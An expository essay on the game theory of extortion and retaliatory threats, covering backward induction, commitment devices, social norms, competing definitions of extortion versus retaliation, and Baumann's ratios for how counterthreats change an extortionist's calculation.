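# Retaliatory threats in extortion games and whether norms against them can be sustained

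## What an extortion game is, and where retaliation enters it

Extortion is a threat to make someone worse off unless they hand something over. Game theorists treat it as a game, a situation in which each party's best choice depends on what the other will do, and ask when the threat works. The obvious deterrent is for the target to threaten retaliation. Since that is also a threat, anyone who wants a rule against threats has to decide how the rule should apply to it.

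*Factors of extortion scenarios*, Tobias Baumann's essay on the conditions that make extortion feasible, gives an example. Alice and Bob own $10,000 each, and each cares equally about every dollar. Alice, the extortionist, has a button that destroys all of Bob's money and costs her $500 to press. She tells Bob, the target, that she will press it unless he sends her $1,000.

The moves come in a fixed order. Alice decides whether to make the threat. If she makes it, Bob pays or refuses. Alice then presses the button or leaves it alone. In a companion essay, *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, Baumann reduces the possible endings to three:

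| Outcome | Alice ends with | Bob ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Bob pays | $11,000 | $9,000 |
| Nothing happens | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Alice carries out the threat | $9,500 | $0 |

The "Nothing happens" row covers both the case where Alice never makes the threat and the case where she makes it, Bob refuses, and she doesn't carry it out. The monetary payoffs are the same in both cases. This row is also the default, meaning what would have happened without a threat, and harm and benefit are measured relative to it. Nobody could dispute the default in this example, but people often do in real quarrels.

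A payment moves money from Bob to Alice and leaves the total at $20,000, while pressing the button destroys $10,500. Once Alice has made the threat, both therefore prefer payment to the button. Baumann notes that in this respect the payoffs are like those of two people bargaining over gains from trade. The difference is that a buyer and a seller are both glad to have met, whereas Bob would have done best if Alice had never spoken to him.

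### Solving the game backwards

Suppose the two meet once, both know all these numbers, and each cares only about their own money. The standard way to solve such a game is backward induction, which means working out what the player would do at the last move and then stepping back to the move before.

Alice moves last. If Bob has refused, she can press the button and end with $9,500 or leave it alone and keep $10,000, so she leaves it alone. Bob can work this out too, so he knows that refusing leaves him with $10,000 and paying leaves him with $9,000, and he refuses. Alice therefore gains nothing by making the threat at the first move, and she won't make it if doing so takes even a little time or loses her a little goodwill.

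A threat is credible when the other side has reason to believe that the threatener will carry it out. The only reason Alice's threat is not credible is that carrying it out would cost her $500. Bob would lose $10,000, but his loss is worth nothing to her when she decides whether to act.

In another pair of plans, Alice will press if Bob refuses, and Bob will pay. Bob would lose $9,000 if he alone changed his plan, and Alice cannot improve on $11,000 by changing hers. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium because neither player gains by changing plans alone. Backward induction rules it out because Alice would not press if Bob actually refused.

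Shavell and Spier (2002), in *Threats Without Binding Commitment*, reached the same result in a general model: a threatener cannot extract money if she cannot bind herself to the threat and carrying it out would leave her worse off. They also considered a threatener who would profit from carrying it out. If the button paid Alice $500 instead of costing her $500, her threat would be believable, but Bob would still have no reason to pay, since she would want to press the button after taking his money too. In a game with a fixed number of periods, she presses it and he pays nothing. Bob might keep her from pressing it only if the game can go on forever, by making a stream of payments that would stop if she pressed. An extortionist therefore has to convince the target both that refusal will bring the harm and that payment will prevent it. When pressing the button costs Alice money, Bob can trust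 that she won't press it after he pays, but she can't convince him that she will press it if he refuses.

The aggressor's threat is also weak because it is all-or-nothing. Schwarz and Sonin (2004), in *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments*, note that a threat that would hurt the aggressor to carry out fails without commitment, even when the parties face each other indefinitely. But they show that she can overcome this by dividing the harm into small pieces, or by taking a visible step that only might set off the disaster, such as firing a shot over someone's head. In their model, this can be enough to make the victim pay, even though the disaster would hurt both sides.

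*Peer effects on compliance with extortive requests* (Andrighetto and Grieco, 2020) describes an earlier experiment in which pairs of players met for a fixed number of rounds. One player demanded money, the other complied or refused, and the first could punish a refusal. Most targets complied, and the players making demands punished more often and more severely as they gained experience. Both results contradict backward induction, which reasons back from the final round and predicts that nobody would ever punish or pay.

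Andrighetto and Grieco's own experiment put 171 participants into groups of three for ten rounds. One player, the extortionist, could demand a share of what the other two had earned in a quiz, and could spend tokens to remove questions from a target's next quiz. Extortionists punished in only a minority of cases. Targets handed over around 30% of what was demanded on average, and 17.5% in the last round, when there was no next quiz and so no way to punish them. The drop suggests that fear of punishment explained part of the paying, but it cannot explain why targets still paid in the last round. Neither experiment quite matches Alice and Bob's game, because a player with rounds still to come may punish to influence what others do later, and Alice's game has no later rounds.

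### Commitment

Alice lacks a way to limit her own choices. The economist Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, gave the classic account of how people do this. He used "commitment" to mean "some voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice", made where the other side can see it. He imagined a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and would like to pay $16,000. Announcing that he will go no higher achieves little, so he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now leave him worse off than not buying, and a seller who knows about the bet can accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

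Alice can do the same. Suppose she signs a contract to hand $600 to a third party if Bob refuses and she fails to press the button. After a refusal, she ends with $9,500 if she presses and $9,400 if she does not, so she presses. Bob has seen the contract and knows he will keep $9,000 if he pays and nothing if he refuses, so he pays. Alice collects her $1,000 without pressing the button or forfeiting the $600. Any forfeit above $500 would have worked. Schelling noted the oddity that someone making such a threat has no incentive to carry out the act, either before the event or after it, but may have a strong incentive to bind herself to it, because the threat can get her what she wants and, if it succeeds, she never has to carry it out.

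Besides contracts, Schelling mentions staking one's reputation, delegating to an agent who is paid for following through, and pretending to want revenge, though he thought this came most easily to people who really did want it. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, adds the tactic of leaving the victim unsure what it would be rational for the threatener to do.

The threat can work even if Bob is not sure that Alice will press. If he puts the chance at *p*, refusing is worth $10,000 × (1 − *p*) to him on average, and paying is worth $9,000, so he does better to pay if *p* is above one in ten. A committed Alice gains $1,000 if Bob pays and loses $500 if he refuses, so the threat is worth making if she thinks the chance of payment is better than one in three.

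Commitments can also fail, which is how the worst row of the table comes about. Bob may not hear of the contract in time, or he may already have committed himself to refusing. The third party may be willing to release Alice for a small fee, and if Bob knows this, the contract is weaker from the start. Once Bob has refused, the threat no longer has a purpose and both he and Alice would like to undo the commitment, but as Schelling observed, they may be unable to do so even together.

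Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, traces much of later game theory back to this analysis of who can and cannot commit. Baumann still lists credibility among his open questions, because threats clearly become more or less believable as the payoffs change, but he has no exact account of how.

### Norms and sanctions

Alice and Bob have so far been alone in the world. Give them neighbours, and what the neighbours think of extortion starts to matter.

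The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) defines social norms as the informal rules that govern behavior in groups and societies. On one influential account, by the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, people conform to a norm because they expect others to conform and believe that others think everyone ought to. By that account, brushing one's teeth in the morning is a habit rather than a norm, because people do it whether or not others do. People enforce norms with sanctions, which range from fines to cold looks.

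A group won't necessarily have the norms that would serve it best. The Stanford entry gives the example of corruption, where enormous social harm has not been enough to change how people behave. Norms can even help the extortionist. Andrighetto and Grieco mention anecdotal evidence of places where people expect one another to pay and shun those who refuse. In one part of their experiment, targets could see what the other target had done. Those who saw that the other had paid at least 30% of the sum demanded then paid 47% on average, while those who saw a smaller payment paid 23%.

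A norm against extortion enters the game as a sanction that lowers Alice's payoff, and its effect depends heavily on which act triggers the sanction. Suppose the neighbours make her lose *s* dollars' worth of money, business or friendship as soon as she makes the threat. Then even if her commitment is unbreakable, she ends with $11,000 − *s* when Bob pays, compared with $10,000 if she had kept quiet, so any sanction above $1,000 deters her.

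Now suppose the neighbours act only if she presses the button. She then loses nothing if Bob pays. The sanction still weakens her threat, because pressing now leaves her with $9,500 − *s*, and her $600 contract stops binding her once *s* exceeds $100. But she can restore the threat by agreeing to a larger forfeit. An extortionist who can commit herself as firmly as she likes and is sure that Bob will pay has little to fear from neighbours who punish only the final harm.

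All this assumes that the neighbours find out and act. Baumann expects extortion to be easier in a population that is indifferent to it or inclined to pay, and pointless in one whose members never give in and are quick to punish. Criminal law is an organised form of this punishment, and he thinks it works reasonably well.

### What exactly people disapprove of

Baumann draws a distinction that poses a problem for any norm against threats. People can disapprove of extortion as a mechanism for getting things, whoever the target is, or they can disapprove of a specific threat, perhaps because they like the target or would hate to see that particular harm done. Those who object to the harm disapprove of the outcome that would follow if the threatener carried out the threat.

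Disapproval of extortion as a mechanism protects people whose values are unusual. Suppose Alice threatens to burn Bob's treasured collection of obsolete railway timetables. His neighbours see the collection as a pile of old paper and may not care if they judge only by the outcome, but they will take his side if they object to extortion itself. Baumann thinks this may make disapproval of the mechanism particularly valuable.

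But Baumann adds that disapproval of extortion may not extend to retaliatory threats, whereas disapproval of the outcome does. Suppose Alice threatens to destroy Bob's money, and Bob answers that if she does, he will destroy hers. Bob only wants the default, in which each keeps what they have, so a neighbour who objects to people enriching themselves by threats has no complaint against him. But if both carry out their threats, Alice and Bob both lose their savings, and a neighbour who objects to that kind of loss will object whoever started the quarrel. Baumann wrote out of concern that agents might one day cause suffering on a very large scale by carrying out threats, and he regarded retaliatory threats as "comparably worrisome".

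A norm against all threats, including retaliatory ones, would condemn the neighbours' own means of enforcing it, because their sanction is a threat to harm Alice if she does a stated thing. It would also condemn Bob's counterthreat. A norm against extortion alone would permit both, but it would leave whatever harm follows when the threat of retaliation fails to deter and somebody has to carry out the threat.

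Should people who hold a norm against threats make an exception for retaliation? If they do, can the norm last, given that someone has to give something up to punish and anyone strong enough to punish is also strong enough to extort?

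## Telling a retaliatory threat from an extortionate one

A rule that condemns extortion and excuses retaliation is only useful to people who can tell the two apart. With Alice and Bob this takes no effort, because everybody agrees that without the threat each would have kept $10,000. These cases take more:

- A hostage-taker will kill his hostage unless he gets a million dollars and safe passage abroad. A police negotiator answers that he will kill the hostage-taker if the hostage dies, and spare him if she goes free.
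- A woman walks down the street with her purse. A thief would like to snatch it, but he can see that she would kick, scratch and call for help.
- A child throws a tantrum on every shopping trip until a parent buys a toy.
- Carol has always done all the cleaning in the flat she shares with Dan. They care about a clean flat almost equally, but Carol cares slightly more, so she always cracks first. One day she tells him that she will stop cleaning altogether unless he does half.
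- In 1962 the United States demands that the Soviet Union take its nuclear missiles out of Cuba, and backs the demand with a blockade.
- A law punishes people who fail to help someone in an emergency.

Most people would call the hostage-taker and the child extortionists, but not the negotiator or the woman with the purse. A good definition has to match those judgments or explain why they are wrong, and it ought to settle Carol's case too.

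### Payoffs alone

The simplest approach is to define extortion by how the two sides rank the possible outcomes of a game like Alice and Bob's. On this definition the threat is extortion if:

1. the extortionist likes the target's giving in better than any other outcome;
2. the target likes giving in less than the default;
3. the extortionist likes carrying out the threat less than backing down, and less than the default;
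4. the target likes the carried-out threat less than the default.

Alice's threat meets all four conditions. The last one distinguishes it from hard bargaining. A seller who says he will walk away unless he gets his price is making a kind of threat, but carrying it out only leaves the buyer where she started. The conditions don't depend on fairness, so if the default is that customers keep buying, many of the boycotts of the American civil rights movement count as extortion, even though the boycotters wanted only fair treatment.

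Condition 3 looks too strict, and little would be lost by dropping it. In the comments on *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”*, an online essay about what people mean by the word, one reader imagines a man who enjoys blowing up cars and demands $10,000 not to blow up yours. He would be glad to carry out the threat, yet his demand seems clearly to be extortion. He may have trouble collecting, because his victim may expect him to blow up the car anyway, but that would only make him an ineffective extortionist.

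A bigger problem is that the definition needs the default. Suppose Alice has no button. Bob keeps his $10,000 in cash in a cellar that is about to flood, and Alice has an old pump that she will otherwise have to pay someone $500 to take away. She offers it to him for $1,000. If he buys it, she ends with $11,000 and he ends with $9,000. If she relents and gives it to him for free, each has $10,000. If he goes without it, she ends with $9,500 and he ends with nothing. These figures are the same as in the button game. The two cases differ only in what happens if Alice never speaks to Bob, since both keep their money in the button game but Bob loses all of his in the flood.

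*Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* raises the same problem from Bob's side. By the time he has to decide, the default is no longer one of his options, so the choice in front of him doesn't show whether he is facing extortion or trade. If he ignores the default, refraining from harm looks the same as doing good, and someone who merely leaves his car undamaged seems to have given him a gift. The essay speculates that "blackmail" may be only a name for the feeling that one shouldn't cooperate, which the mind produces in a way nobody fully understands. In that case, anyone following the rule "don't give in to blackmail" has to rely mostly on intuition to decide when it applies.

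People can choose different defaults. If the default is the situation just before the negotiator spoke, the hostage-taker stands to collect a million dollars, so letting the hostage go for nothing is worse for him, and dying is worse still. If the negotiator would also rather not kill anybody, he meets all four conditions and is an extortionist. But if the default is the day before the kidnapping, the hostage-taker can release the hostage and be no worse off than he was, so condition 2 fails and the negotiator is not an extortionist. Similarly, Carol's strike is extortion if the default is that she does all the cleaning, but not if the default is that each of them does half.

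### A reputation for refusing

A definition of extortion that doesn't mention the default would be convenient, and the precommitment test is one candidate. Under this test, an offer is extortion if the target would have done best had the person making it been certain in advance that the target would refuse, and if that person knows this.

The idea is attractive because it sorts these cases correctly. A shopkeeper's customers want him to know that they buy his goods, because otherwise he won't stock them. Bob wants Alice to be sure that he never pays, because then she has no reason to threaten him. Similarly, a parent wants a child to know that the parent never gives in to tantrums, because then the child has no reason to scream.

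The precommitment test misclassifies the negotiator. The hostage-taker could have hired an accomplice to kill the hostage automatically if the money did not arrive. If the accomplice's professional reputation depended on following the original instructions, whatever the hostage-taker said later, the negotiator's threat would have been pointless and the hostage-taker's position much stronger. The negotiator knows this and is relieved that the hostage-taker didn't think of it, so the test counts the negotiator as an extortionist.

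By the same reasoning, the woman with the purse is extorting good behaviour from everyone she passes. She is visibly the sort of person who would fight back, so she is in effect offering everyone on the street a deal: leave my purse alone and I won't kick you. She also knows that thieves in general would do best if she were certain they would take the purse however hard she fought, and that a thief might make her certain by looking frightening enough.

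Carol's case is less clear. If Dan had convincingly sworn beforehand never to clean anything, she would not have bothered with an ultimatum. That makes her an extortionist, unless the oath would have backfired. Carol might have responded by moving out, throwing him out, or stopping cleaning anyway because she preferred a dirty, fair flat to a clean, unfair one. Whether her threat was extortionate depends on what she would have done, which she may not know herself.

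The test also counts ordinary haggling as extortion. In Schelling's example, a house buyer would pay up to $20,000, and the seller would accept $16,000 rather than lose the sale. Suppose the seller asks for $19,000. The buyer would have done best if the seller had been certain that the buyer would refuse that price, because the seller would then have asked for less. If the seller knows this, asking for $19,000 is extortion under the test.

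All these involve a demand that works only because the other side might give in. Retaliatory threats also fit that description, because nobody can deter a thief who is immune to threats. Anyone who used this test to decide which threats to ignore would have to ignore threats from the police too.

One could fix it by adding that extortion must aim at acquiring something. This would exclude the woman, who only wants to keep what she has, but not the negotiator, who wants the hostage-taker to hand over the hostage. To exclude him too, one has to say that the hostage-taker never had a right to keep the hostage.

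### Rights

That reply leads to the rights test. An extortionist threatens trouble to get something he has no right to, while the woman with the purse threatens trouble to keep what is hers. The test gives the expected answer for the child, who has no right to a toy, and for the negotiator, who is defending the hostage's right to her life. Bob's counterthreat also passes, since he only wants to keep his own savings.

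These answers depend on everybody already knowing who owns what. Nobody disputes who owns the purse, but Dan may or may not have a right to Carol's cleaning. If they agreed when he moved in that she would clean and he would pay more of the rent, she is threatening to break a bargain to get better terms. If she has just been putting up with him, she is withdrawing a favour. The rights test can't classify her threat until somebody has settled what flatmates owe each other.

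What counts as "trouble" also depends on an assumed default. A man selling a lamp wants money that isn't his and will keep the lamp if he doesn't get it. Nobody calls this trouble, because everyone assumes that a lamp stays with its owner until he sells it.

Philosophers have had a version of this argument for decades. Kiener's encyclopedia article *Coercion* describes "moralised" views, on which a proposal is coercive only if it is illegitimate. On these views, an employer coerces by saying "sleep with me or I will fire you" but not by saying "do your job or I will fire you". Opponents answer that a robber who says "give me the money or I will shoot" and a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" are both coercing someone. They also object that the moralised views are circular. If a threat counts as coercion only because it is wrong, then calling it coercion cannot explain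 why it is wrong. A norm against extortion has the same weakness if "extortion" simply means threatening people for things you have no right to, because two people who disagree about their rights can both accept the norm without settling their dispute.

The rights test also leaves out the content of the threat. Suppose the negotiator threatens to kill the hostage-taker's mother, or everyone in the hostage-taker's village. He is still protecting the hostage's rights, but most people would now consider him an extortionist too. Whether a threat is retaliatory and how far retaliation may go are separate questions, but a definition based only on what the threatener is protecting omits the second.

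### Trade, extortion and retaliation

Baumann's *Factors of extortion scenarios* defines trade, extortion and retaliation. In trade, both parties change what they do in a way that leaves each better off than the default. In extortion, one party demands resources, such as money or time, and threatens to make the other worse off than the default if refused. Carrying out the threat usually harms the extortionist too, though Baumann does not require this. Retaliation also leaves both parties worse off, but it is a response to something uncooperative or harmful that the other party has done.

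Considering what triggers a threat helps classify it. The negotiator will act only if the hostage-taker kills somebody, and the woman only if the thief grabs her purse. Killing somebody and grabbing a purse are plainly harmful, so both threats are retaliatory, and it no longer matters what a more determined thief might have gained. The child screams because the parent hasn't bought a toy, which harms nobody, so the child's threat isn't retaliatory. This approach handles the easy cases better than any of those above.

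Carol, though, fits two of the definitions. She is an extortionist because she wants some of Dan's time and will leave him worse off than he is now if he doesn't give it. She is also retaliating, because Dan is being uncooperative by refusing to do his share. Even Alice could claim to be retaliating, by saying that Bob is being uncooperative by not paying her. Nobody would believe her, but only because everyone agrees that Bob owes her nothing.

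The duty to rescue raises a different problem. Baumann considers defining the default as what people would do if they only maximised their own utility. A pure egoist would leave a stranger to drown. Baumann accepts that a law punishing him for this is technically extortion, because it threatens to make him worse off than the default unless he gives up his time. But Baumann doesn't conclude that the law is wrong. The average person is better off with it and has reason to support it. One could even read it as a trade in which everyone gives up the freedom to walk past in return for a better chance of being rescued.

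He suspects that people judge a practice by whether it leaves the average agent better or worse off than if the practice did not exist. They condemn extortion because it leaves most people worse off, and they tolerate retaliation, at least when it is proportionate, because it can keep people cooperating. This plausibly explains why the two words sound so different, whether or not it works as a moral argument. But it is a way of judging practices, so it doesn't help Carol and Dan, who can't agree which practice they are engaged in.

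### Where the default comes from

Philosophers and lawyers have proposed several rules for finding the default. The best known come from Robert Nozick, who in 1969 distinguished what normally happens from what morally ought to happen. Kiener retells his example of a slave owner who beats his slave every morning, and who one day says he won't do it tomorrow if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen. Nozick's solution was to use whichever course of events the recipient prefers, so the slave has received a threat. That seems right for the slave, but critics objected to giving the recipient's preference so much weight. The rule also doesn't settle a quarrel with threats on both sides, because each party is a recipient and may prefer a different course.

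The philosopher Harry Frankfurt objected to using the normal course of events as the baseline at all. An ethics course handout, *Coercion* (2026), gives the example of a merchant who raises his prices. His customers are worse off than they were, but he has only made them a poorer offer. Frankfurt's alternative, a "subtraction baseline", is what would happen without the threatener's own contribution. Without Carol the flat would be dirty, so her strike leaves Dan no worse off than if she weren't there. By the same test, a passer-by who will rescue a drowning child only for $1,000 is making an offer, because the child would drown without him. A commenter on *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* uses the same example and thinks it feels like blackmail, which seems right.

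Another commenter suggests taking the default to be what the other person would do if he thought you did not respond to incentives. A passer-by who asks for $1,000 to save the child is then blackmailing you if he is decent and would have saved the child anyway, but offering a trade if he cares nothing for children and would have walked on. The commenter recognized that this rewards people for becoming callous, or even cruel, so that their threats will pass for offers.

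Elhauge (2016), in *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings*, developed a stricter version for American law. A threat is "contrived" if the threatener would not have done the thing had it been impossible to make the threat. If he would have done it anyway, he is only giving a warning, and banning warnings does not help the recipient, who would then suffer the same harm without notice. Elhauge explains a 2012 Supreme Court ruling in these terms. Congress had threatened to take away states' existing funds for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for poorer people, unless they agreed to expand it. Almost nobody in Congress wanted to abolish the existing programme, so the threat was contrived, and the Court struck it down. But the Court let Congress withhold the new money from states that refused, because Congress would never have offered that money without the expansion.

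This closes the loophole for people who make themselves callous, because steps that someone takes only to be able to make threats do not turn a threat into a warning. Alice's $600 contract makes her threat believable, but she would never have signed it if she couldn't tell Bob about it, so the threat is still contrived. The test is also purely factual, which Elhauge considers its great advantage over Nozick's.

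Elhauge meant the test for threats to do lawful things, so applying it to kidnappers stretches it, but the result is still useful. The woman with the purse would kick a thief whether or not she could warn him first, so her threat is a warning. But suppose the negotiator threatens to kill the hostage-taker only because the threat might save the hostage. If killing him after she is dead would achieve nothing and give the negotiator no satisfaction, he would not do it without the power to threaten, so his threat is contrived. An angrier negotiator, who would have killed the man out of revenge anyway, is only giving a warning. If Bob promises to retaliate purely to deter Alice, his counterthreat is contrived, just as her threat is. Many retaliatory threats are made for effect in this way, so the test does not separate them from extortion.

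Facts about what someone would have done can also be hard to interpret. A photographer who takes pictures of an adulterous couple and sells them to the couple is a blackmailer. If the couple walked into a picture of something else, he might say that he is charging for the trouble of suppressing it. Now suppose photographers work wherever they like, but only those who happen to work near places where lovers meet earn enough to stay in business. None of them set out to threaten anyone, but couples face much the same demands as if they all had.

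According to *Notes to Coercion*, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Alan Wertheimer accepted several baselines as useful and thought the choice between them depends on what is at issue. This is reasonable for someone analysing a case at leisure, but it is less helpful to people in a dispute, because they will also disagree about what is at issue.

### Extortion by gift

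So far the threatened act has been unpleasant in itself. Ramírez, Nagel and colleagues (2025), in *Non-coercive extortion in game theory*, show that an extortionist can even threaten to give somebody money. Their example is a game between two players, Row and Column, who choose at the same time. The first number in each cell is Row's payoff in euros and the second is Column's.

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
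|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | 4, 4 | 8, 6 |
| Row plays Bottom | 6, 8 | 10, 10 |

Row does better playing Bottom whatever Column does, and Column does better playing Right whatever Row does. Both therefore get 10, the most either could get. An outsider now tells Row, "Pay me 2 euros, or I will give Column 3 euros whenever Column plays Left."

If Row refuses, the promised 3 euros raise Column's payoffs from Left to 7 and 11, compared with 6 and 10 from Right, so Column switches to Left. Row's best choice is still Bottom, but it now earns Row only 6. Paying leaves Row with 8, so Row pays. The outsider could have demanded anything below 4 euros, and had to promise Column more than 2. As with Alice, the outsider must commit to the threat, because after a refusal they would rather keep the 3 euros. Ramírez and colleagues point out that smart contracts can provide this commitment. These are programs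 on a public ledger that pay out automatically when a condition holds.

In a stranger version, the outsider offers the money to the target. Column now gets 6 at Top-Left and 4 at Top-Right, and the other payoffs stay the same. The outsider demands 2 euros from Row and threatens to give Row 3 euros whenever Row plays Top if Row refuses. The bonus makes Top the better choice for Row whatever Column does. Column sees this and moves to Left, so Row ends up with 7 including the bonus, whereas paying the 2 euros would have left Row with 8.

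By their count, 56.25% of all games with two players and two actions each are open to the first scheme, and about 17% to the second. Any game with a single stable outcome that is the best possible for one of the players is open to the first. Games where that outcome is best for both are the most exposed, because the extortionist can target either player. The argument assumes that the players are selfish, know all the payoffs and believe the commitment. The percentages are not a forecast of how often people would pay.

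The outsider's threat is a hard case for anyone who hopes to recognise extortion by the threatened act. It meets all four payoff conditions, and Row would have done best as a known refuser, so it counts as extortion on both of those definitions. But giving Column 3 euros violates no right of Row's, and Column has every right to play Left. On some of the moralised views that Kiener describes, a threat is coercive only if the threatened act would wrong the target, or is at least of a kind that normally wrongs people. It is hard to see any coercion here on those views. On others, a threat to do something legitimate can also be coercive if the act is unduly connected to the demand, as when someone threatens to report a person's crimes unless that person joins a clinical trial. The outsider's threat might be coercive on those views, but deciding whether it is would require an account of what makes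 a connection undue.

Retaliation can take the same form. Row might threaten to reward one of the outsider's competitors if the outsider pays Column. A norm that only listed forbidden acts, such as violence and the destruction of property, would cover neither the extortion nor the retaliation. It is also not obvious whom Row may threaten. Column's switch to Left harms Row, which on Baumann's definition is enough to make a threat against the switch retaliatory, even though Column only took a better offer.

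### When both sides say they are retaliating

The payoffs cannot show which of two threats is extortionate, so people who want to excuse retaliation have to judge the threats against a default that comes from outside the payoffs. Serious disputes are often about what that default should be.

In 1962 the Americans took it as obvious that the default was a Cuba without nuclear missiles. They thought the Soviet Union was recklessly violating it, and saw their blockade as a response to a hostile act. The Soviets found it just as obvious that a country could station missiles on an ally's territory, as the Americans were doing in Turkey. To them the blockade was an attempt to take away that right, and any Soviet threat against it was retaliation. Once the Soviet ships were on their way to the blockade, one could even argue that the default had become nuclear war, and compared with that, hardly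 any demand would count as extortion.

The same thing happens in smaller disputes. When a company wants to cut wages, the union can cite a long-standing policy of decent pay, and management can cite one of making a profit. The discussion of *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* gives the example of a firefighters' strike, in which the union and city hall accuse each other of endangering the public. One participant compares this to the game of chicken, in which each side does best by standing firm while the other yields, and both do badly if neither yields. If the default is that both yield, then when both stand firm, each makes the other worse off than the default. Each is right to feel blackmailed and can describe its own stubbornness as a response to the other's.

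People who understand this try to change the default before they make any demand. A negotiator says that he personally would accept the terms, but that he can't promise to control his army once it arrives, or that his president is crazy and needs some concession to calm him down. He presents the attack as the default and himself as asking for help to prevent it. In Elhauge's terms, he is passing off a contrived threat as a warning, and the other side may be unable to check.

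A norm that permits retaliation and forbids extortion therefore needs a default that people agreed on before their dispute. Otherwise, everyone who makes a threat can believe the norm permits it, and bystanders have to guess who started it. Agreeing on a default probably matters more than choosing exactly the right one, because people can plan around a default they know. Carol and Dan, for example, could agree on a cleaning rota. It might be slightly unfair, but if Dan skipped his week and Carol stopped cleaning in response, neither would have much doubt that Carol was retaliating.

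## How a counterthreat changes the extortionist's calculation

Suppose everybody agrees on the default, so nobody will mistake Bob for the extortionist if he answers Alice's threat with one of his own. His counterthreat will deter her if it makes her expect to lose more than she can hope to gain. Baumann's *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* describes an extortionist's position with three ratios, which show how much a counterthreat helps Bob.

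The game has three possible endings: Bob pays (*a*), nothing happens (*b*), or Alice carries out the threat (*c*). A subscript 1 marks Alice's money and a subscript 2 marks Bob's.

- *r*₁ = (*a*₁ − *b*₁) / (*b*₁ − *c*₁) is what the extortionist gains if the target pays, divided by what she loses if she has to carry out the threat. Alice can gain $1,000 or lose $500, so *r*₁ is 2.
- *r*₂ = (*b*₂ − *a*₂) / (*a*₂ − *c*₂) is what the target loses by paying, divided by how much more he loses if he refuses and she strikes. For Bob this is $1,000 over $9,000, or 0.11.
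- *t* = (*b*₂ − *c*₂) / (*b*₁ − *c*₁) is the harm to the target divided by the cost to the extortionist. Alice spends $500 to destroy $10,000, so *t* is 20.

Baumann expects extortion to work well only if *r*₁ is above 1, *r*₂ is below 1 and *t* is above 1. If pressing the button cost Alice $5,000, for example, *r*₁ would be 0.2 and she would be risking much more than she stood to gain. If she demanded $9,000, *r*₂ would be 9 and Bob would save almost nothing by paying. If the button wiped out her own savings along with his, *t* would be 1 and he would find it hard to believe that she would press it. Baumann presents these cut-offs as rules of thumb.

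For an extortionist who has committed herself, *r*₁ also determines how likely payment must be for her to break even. If *p* is the chance that Bob pays, Alice breaks even when *p*(*a*₁ − *b*₁) = (1 − *p*)(*b*₁ − *c*₁). Dividing both sides by *b*₁ − *c*₁ gives *p* × *r*₁ = 1 − *p*, so *p* = 1/(1 + *r*₁). When *r*₁ is 2, *p* is one in three, the same chance Alice needed before.

### Bob's button

Now suppose Bob also has a button, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own, and he is certain to press it if she presses hers. Baumann points out in *Factors of extortion scenarios* that this is equivalent to a game in which Bob has no button and Alice's destroys $2,500 of her own money and $11,000 of his. (Bob only has $10,000, so he would end up $1,000 in debt.) Alice has five times as much to lose as before. Her *r*₁ drops to 0.4, *t* drops to 4.4, and she now needs Bob to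 pay more than five times in seven.

Like a sanction from the neighbours, the button also undoes her $600 contract. She would now need a forfeit above $2,500.

Baumann gives the Cold War as a real example. Either superpower could have done the other enormous harm, and the victim would have lost far less by paying than by suffering a nuclear attack, so *t* and *r*₂ both favoured extortion. But "give us money or we drop a nuclear bomb on you" would still have made little sense, because the other side could have retaliated with its own bomb.

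But the counterthreat also lowers Bob's *r*₂ from 0.11 to 0.10, because refusing now puts $11,000 at risk instead of $10,000. If he thinks Alice might really press, his promise to retaliate gives him more reason to pay her. The effect is small here, but it grows with the cost of retaliating.

A bigger problem is that Alice can ask for more. Baumann leaves open how an extortionist would choose her demand, but his cut-offs limit her choice. To keep *r*₁ above 1, she must demand more than it would cost her to carry out the threat, and to keep *r*₂ below 1, she must demand less than half of the harm she threatens. Bob's button moves the range of demands that meet both conditions from $500–$5,000 to $2,500–$5,500.

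| | *r*₁ | *r*₂ | *t* | Alice needs Bob to pay with a chance above | Bob does better to pay if he puts the chance that she strikes above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No counterthreat, demand of $1,000 | 2 | 0.11 | 20 | 33% | 10% |
| Certain counterthreat, demand of $1,000 | 0.4 | 0.10 | 4.4 | 71% | 9% |
| Certain counterthreat, demand of $4,000 | 1.6 | 0.57 | 4.4 | 38% | 36% |

Bob's button therefore protects him better from small demands than from large ones. A demand of $4,000 meets all three of Baumann's conditions, although Alice now has to convince Bob that the chance she will strike is more than one in three. Bob would need a button that destroyed at least $5,000 of her money to rule out every demand.

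### Why Bob might not press it

So far we have assumed that Bob is certain to retaliate. But once Alice has struck, he has no money left, and pressing his button would put him $1,000 in debt without recovering any of his loss. If he cares only about his own money, he won't press it, and if Alice knows this, *r*₁ returns to 2.

Shavell and Spier's result about costly threats without commitment applies to Bob's threat as well as Alice's. If neither can commit, both threats are empty, so Bob's inability to commit does him no harm. He needs a counterthreat only if Alice can commit to her threat, and then he must find a way to commit to his own.

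The victim doesn't have to make retaliation certain. If Alice puts the chance that he retaliates at *q*, she expects striking to cost her $500 + $2,000 × *q*. A one-in-four chance raises this expected cost to $1,000, which brings *r*₁ down to 1.

Bob could sign a contract like Alice's that makes him forfeit more than $1,000 if he fails to retaliate, but it can deter her only if she learns of it before she binds herself. If she has already made a commitment she can't undo, Bob's contract can't stop her from striking after a refusal and only adds $3,000 to the damage.

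A threatener can also make a threat credible by less formal means than a contract. Ellsberg noted that a threatener can appear irrational, or actually be irrational, as he thought Hitler was. Baumann suggests that people find it psychologically easier to commit to counterthreats than to extortion, because they are retaliating. Schelling gives an example that fits this in *The Art of Commitment*. When Churchill said the British would fight on the beaches, nobody supposed that he had sat up all night checking whether that was the right policy. Declaring war on Germany over Poland, by contrast, was a policy decision rather than a reflex. A threat needs less support from contracts when people expect the threatener to carry it out by reflex.

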